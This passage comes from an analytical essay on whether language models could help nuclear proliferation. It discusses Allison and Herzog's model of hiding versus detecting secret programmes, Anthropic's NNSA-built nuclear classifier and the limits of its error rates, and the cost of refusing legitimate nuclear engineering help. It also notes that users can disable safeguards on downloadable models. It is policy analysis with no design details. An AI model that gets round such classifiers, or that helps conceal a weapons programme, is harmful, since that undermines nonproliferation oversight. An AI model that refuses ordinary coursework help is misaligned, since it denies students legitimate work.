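The best evidence for this view predates language models. Estimates in the Nth Country Experiment's cost appendix imply that eliminating the design work would hardly have changed the cost of a whole programme.

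The two recent documents add less support than they seem to. Both come from the same series of workshops in 2025. The Forum paid for the workshops, and its member companies have an interest in the conclusion that guards matter more than models. The workshops also deliberately excluded weapon design, because judging it requires classified information. They covered theft and sabotage instead, and the experts expected models to help attackers mostly by gathering and combining public information about nuclear sites, though some pointed out that older software can also sift large amounts of data. The workshops therefore started from the claim that design knowledge matters less and did not test it.

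### A race between hiding and finding

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) are more worried. They focus on states, and on whether anyone would notice a secret programme in time to stop it.

Inspectors and intelligence agencies mostly watch for fissile material production, because enrichment and reprocessing need large plants or release traces that instruments can detect. Turning the material into a weapon can be done in small laboratories and is much harder to observe. Allison and Herzog think several technologies are making the whole process easier to hide. Simulation may replace some experiments that outsiders could have seen, and automated manufacturing may reduce the need for conspicuous factories and imports. Language models may supply some of the tacit knowledge that a government would otherwise have to recruit experts for.

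Companies improve their models at mathematics, programming and science because customers pay for those skills, which can also be used for weapons work even if nobody trains a model for it. There is no such market for detecting secret weapons programmes, and governments tend to improve detection in jumps after a crisis, as they did when inspectors discovered the extent of Iraq's secret programme in 1991.

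The political scientist Alexander Montgomery suggests that states may struggle to make new technology work in a nuclear programme. Earlier technologies often disappointed because they were complex and the institutions that adopted them were weak. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is already everywhere, so most states will have people who know how to use it, much as Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists became the core of its military drone force. This is a good answer for software that people already use at work, but it is less convincing for physics codes, where reactor engineers found that a team needs experienced analysts who check one another's models.

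To explore the race, Allison and Herzog built a simple mathematical model. It gives states that want to hide a programme a score of 20 at the start, and gives those trying to find one a score of 50. After $t$ years the hiders' score is

$$P(t) = \frac{120}{1 + 5e^{-gt}}$$

which rises steeply at first and then levels off towards 120. The growth rate $g$ depends on how quickly AI and the other technologies improve. The finders' score rises in steps, to 55 after three years and 59 after seven. While the finders are well ahead they detect nearly every secret programme, and once they are well behind they detect only one in ten. The model assumes that some state starts a secret programme once every 20 years on average, or up to four times as often if states respond to weak detection.

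The table gives the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years.

| Doubling time of the technologies that help hiders | Ordinary detection upgrades | Large, early upgrades | Ordinary upgrades, states respond to weak detection | Large, early upgrades, states respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

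Allison and Herzog say the model is a way to structure the problem, not a forecast, and its percentages deserve no more weight than that. The assumed number of attempts limits how high many of the percentages can go. With one attempt every 20 years, the chance that any state tries within a decade is only 39 per cent, so a result of 33 per cent means that most attempts escape detection.

One of the most reassuring results also depends on ending the analysis at ten years. With large, early upgrades, the finders reach 82 points after six years. Allison and Herzog treat slow-growing hiders as never catching up, but by their own formula the hiders pass 82 points after about 10.3 years. Early investment in detection would still provide a valuable delay, but the investment would have to continue.

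The model combines simulation, manufacturing and AI in one score, so it cannot show how much of the extra risk would come from language models. The general argument is stronger than the numbers because it identifies a stage of a weapons programme that is hard to see and gives a plausible reason why commercial technology might improve faster than detection.

### Doubts about the models

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, doubts that the models contain enough nuclear knowledge to be dangerous. According to the institute's summary of her comments to the magazine WIRED, she argues that a language model is limited by its training data, so if Anthropic's model Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, a safeguard against revealing them serves no purpose. She called the company's promise that Claude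 won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon "security theater".

Her argument fits two parts of the calculation gap well. A model can't reproduce test data it has never seen, and more reasoning won't produce measurements that nobody has published. Her argument is weaker on the other parts. The Nth Country physicists had no access to secrets either, yet Livermore seems to have thought their design would produce a substantial explosion. A model that reasons well from open literature could be useful without containing anything classified.

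Calculation errors are a second reason for doubt. They were common in the Los Alamos study of fusion questions, and a nuclear design can tolerate few of them.

However, a model with access to a physics code doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself. Its remaining mistakes are mostly in the input file, and PHITSBench showed that better reference material could eliminate many of them. Models have also improved a great deal since Khlaaf spoke in 2025. Doubts about their reliability are still a good reason to distrust an unchecked answer, but a poor basis for predicting what the models will be unable to do in a few years.

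### A state that already has material

The three arguments partly concern different cases:

| Argument | Who would use the model | Kind of device | What the model would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material is the barrier (Lackner and Kara, Frontier Model Forum) | Mainly a small group | Crude | Mostly saved time in gathering public information |
| Hiding gets easier (Allison and Herzog) | A state | Any, including new kinds of advanced weapon | Saved time at first, perhaps new ability later |
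| Models are unreliable (Khlaaf) | Anyone | Not specified | Very little |

A state that already has nuclear material is the hardest case for the first argument and a useful test of all three arguments. Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced countries that know how to make such material but have not built weapons. Suppose one of these countries has a stock of the material from a civil programme, and its government secretly decides to build a bomb.

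This government has already overcome the most expensive barrier, obtaining the material. If the material is under international inspection, there is still some protection, because the government has to remove it without anyone noticing. Inspectors aim for about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a significant diversion. If the stock is outside inspection, the argument about material does not apply, and the remaining obstacles are design, engineering and secrecy.

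The argument about hiding is strongest in this case because the government can skip the stage that outsiders watch most closely. The 30-point lead that the finders start with in Allison and Herzog's model is probably too large here.

How much language models would add is less clear. A country that makes its own nuclear material usually has reactor engineers and physicists who run transport codes every week. A model might save them months, but they could do most of the calculations without it. A country that imported its material as reactor fuel may have fewer such people and more to gain from a model.

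A language model could also help keep a programme secret by reducing the number of people who need to know about it. Suppose each person in a secret programme has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of exposing it, deliberately or by accident. A programme of 200 people lasting three years then has a 45 per cent chance of exposure. If software replaces ten theorists, the chance falls only to 43 per cent. If AI and automated manufacturing together cut the staff to 50, it falls to 14 per cent. The French and British programmes had hundreds of people or more before their first tests, only some of whom worked on calculations. Easier calculation alone would therefore do little to hide a programme, and fears of undetected programmes depend much more on automating the engineering.

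The models' errors matter less to this government than to a small group, because the government's physicists can catch many of them. The physicists would still have no test data.

The lack of test data would limit an advanced design more than a crude one. Allison and Herzog expect established nuclear states, which have test data, to benefit from AI as well, much as the Energy Department's analysts in 1998 expected them to benefit from fast computers.

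Over the next few years, the most likely effect in this case seems to be saving time for people who could already do the work. This judgement is based on how civil engineers use physics codes and on the history of earlier programmes, not on direct evidence.

### Anthropic's nuclear classifier

AI companies have to choose their safeguards before anyone settles this argument. The best-documented safeguard is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories as a spam filter does. Anthropic developed it with the Energy Department's laboratories and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile.

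In April 2024, according to Anthropic, the company and the NNSA began assessing whether its models could contribute to nuclear proliferation. NNSA staff spent a year in a secure environment trying to draw dangerous answers from Claude. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that in October 2024 President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings. Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA seems to have published how well Claude answered the testers' questions.

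The NNSA then listed signs that distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic to see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, which it announced on 21 August 2025. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) said the classifier was meant to distinguish a scientist asking about reactors from a spy seeking weapons secrets.

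The classifier was hard to test because the NNSA could not reveal everything it knew and Anthropic did not want to hand over its customers' conversations. They instead tested it on artificial conversations that Anthropic generated from the NNSA's examples. There were more than 300 of them, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the conversations about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms. It labelled 96.2 per cent of all the conversations correctly. These appear to be the only published error rates for a nuclear safeguard on a language model.

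The three figures can also be used to estimate roughly how many of the test conversations were concerning. If the classifier's only errors were missing 5.2 per cent of concerning conversations, and those misses were 3.8 per cent of all conversations, then about 73 per cent of the conversations were concerning. In a test of 300, that is about 219 concerning conversations, of which the classifier missed about 11, and 81 harmless ones.

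Raising no false alarms in 81 attempts is a good result, but the true false-alarm rate could still be fairly high. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.6 per cent of harmless conversations would have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none in a sample of 81.

Even a much lower rate of false alarms matters when almost everyone is innocent. Suppose people have 100,000 conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects and ten of them are serious attempts to develop a weapon. The classifier would catch nine or ten. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in a hundred would be real. Someone would have to examine every flag, or the company would have to use a second filter.

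When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some real conversations that were only about the news. A second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless because it had more context. The classifier also correctly flagged test conversations by Anthropic staff who did not know it was running. At the time of the announcement, it monitored only part of Claude's traffic. Anthropic says it performed well but gives no error rates for real conversations.

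The test is also limited because the NNSA's knowledge shaped both the classifier and its test examples. The result therefore mainly shows that the classifier applies the agency's list correctly. If the list omits some kind of misuse, the test probably does too.

### Requests that look alike

Anthropic says a model that is too cautious might refuse to help with nuclear engineering coursework, while one that is too permissive might help someone dangerous.

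Physics codes make this dilemma worse because an input file doesn't state the user's purpose. Reactor designers, students, hospital physicists and the people who check that stored fuel is safe all ask for help with neutronics, and many of their questions and error messages are nearly the same. Nobody seems to have published a test of how well a classifier handles requests to write or repair input files, and the published results for whole conversations about nuclear weapons don't measure this.

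Refusing all such requests would be simple, but many of the students who learn these codes at university would lose a useful tutor. The refusals would do little to stop a state that has its own reactor engineers.

Companies could instead ask who the user is, as RSICC does before it releases a code. Anthropic already does this in other fields. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, but only vetted people and organisations get direct access to the more permissive Mythos. A similar arrangement for nuclear engineering would let a company learn a user's employer and purpose. The company might also be able to see what approved users calculate with the model's help, which RSICC cannot do once it has sent out a code.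 Reactor companies with trade secrets might object to sharing their calculations in this way.

None of this works for models that anyone can download. Lackner and Kara warn that users can disable the safeguards on such models and that the developer can't see what users do on their own computers. The downloadable models are not far behind on the basics, as gpt-oss-120B's results on the nuclear engineering textbook questions showed. Lackner and Kara conclude that most of the responsibility will fall on the people who protect nuclear sites and material.

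### What the companies test

Companies publish safety frameworks, which describe the risks they look for and how they respond, and system cards, which report the tests of a particular model. Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. But the contents page of its 1 September 2026 system card lists sections on chemical and biological weapons and on cybersecurity, and none on nuclear weapons.

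The Anthropic card uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical education produce and use a known type of weapon. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new type. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher. Equivalent thresholds for nuclear weapons would have to specify whether the user already had fissile material, because that affects how useful the help is.

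The card's experiments are also the closest available evidence on whether a model can replace expertise. In one, five biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in language models to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. The two teams that included experts in plant disease did slightly better than the other three, but the graders could not reliably tell which kind of team had written a plan. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

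That result supports the view that models can give people new abilities as well as save them time. But the participants already had doctorates in biology, and they produced only a written plan, which nobody tested by growing a plant. Other testers found that the model's output included order-of-magnitude errors and guessed figures. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such mistakes, while other users carried them forward. A model with the same pattern of errors would be dangerous to rely on in nuclear work and rather unhelpful to a beginner.

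Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been hiring nuclear specialists. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic advertised for an "Enforcement Analyst focused on Radiological & Nuclear Harms", one of several posts enforcing its rules on misuse. An earlier Google DeepMind advertisement, *Nuclear Engineer (2 year Fixed Term Contract)*, compared writing safety tests for models to writing exams for students.

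A more recent DeepMind job advertisement is more relevant to calculation. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google's DeepMind Quietly Hiring Nuclear Physicists* that the company wants a physicist or nuclear engineer who has worked with an American government laboratory. The person hired would assess how far models could assist weapons proliferation. The advertisement mentions radiation hydrodynamics, the study of moving matter in which radiation carries much of the energy. The company evidently takes the possibility of help with difficult physics seriously enough to pay for a test of it, but the advertisement is not evidence that its models can provide such help.

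The tests have to stay unclassified, so DeepMind prefers candidates who can devise "dual use science proxies", which are harmless problems that require similar skills. Many astrophysics problems, for example, involve radiation hydrodynamics and have published solutions.

Companies need proxies partly because of the secrecy law that covered even the Nth Country physicists' own ideas. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* calls it conceivable that AI companies will run into the same law. An outside researcher who tested a model directly might therefore be unable to lawfully publish its answers or even keep them.

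The Frontier Model Forum also wants tests that need no classified information. It says that without realistic details of the threat, companies find it hard to design good tests or to decide what score should worry them. Governments can fill part of this gap. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that by September 2025, American and British government testers had access to the company's systems at several stages of development. It mentions cybersecurity and intelligence analysis rather than nuclear weapons.

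Proxies have a validation problem much like that of physics codes. A high score on an astrophysics problem predicts skill at a weapons problem only if the two problems are similar enough, and outsiders cannot check this. People with security clearances could, but they probably could not publish the results.
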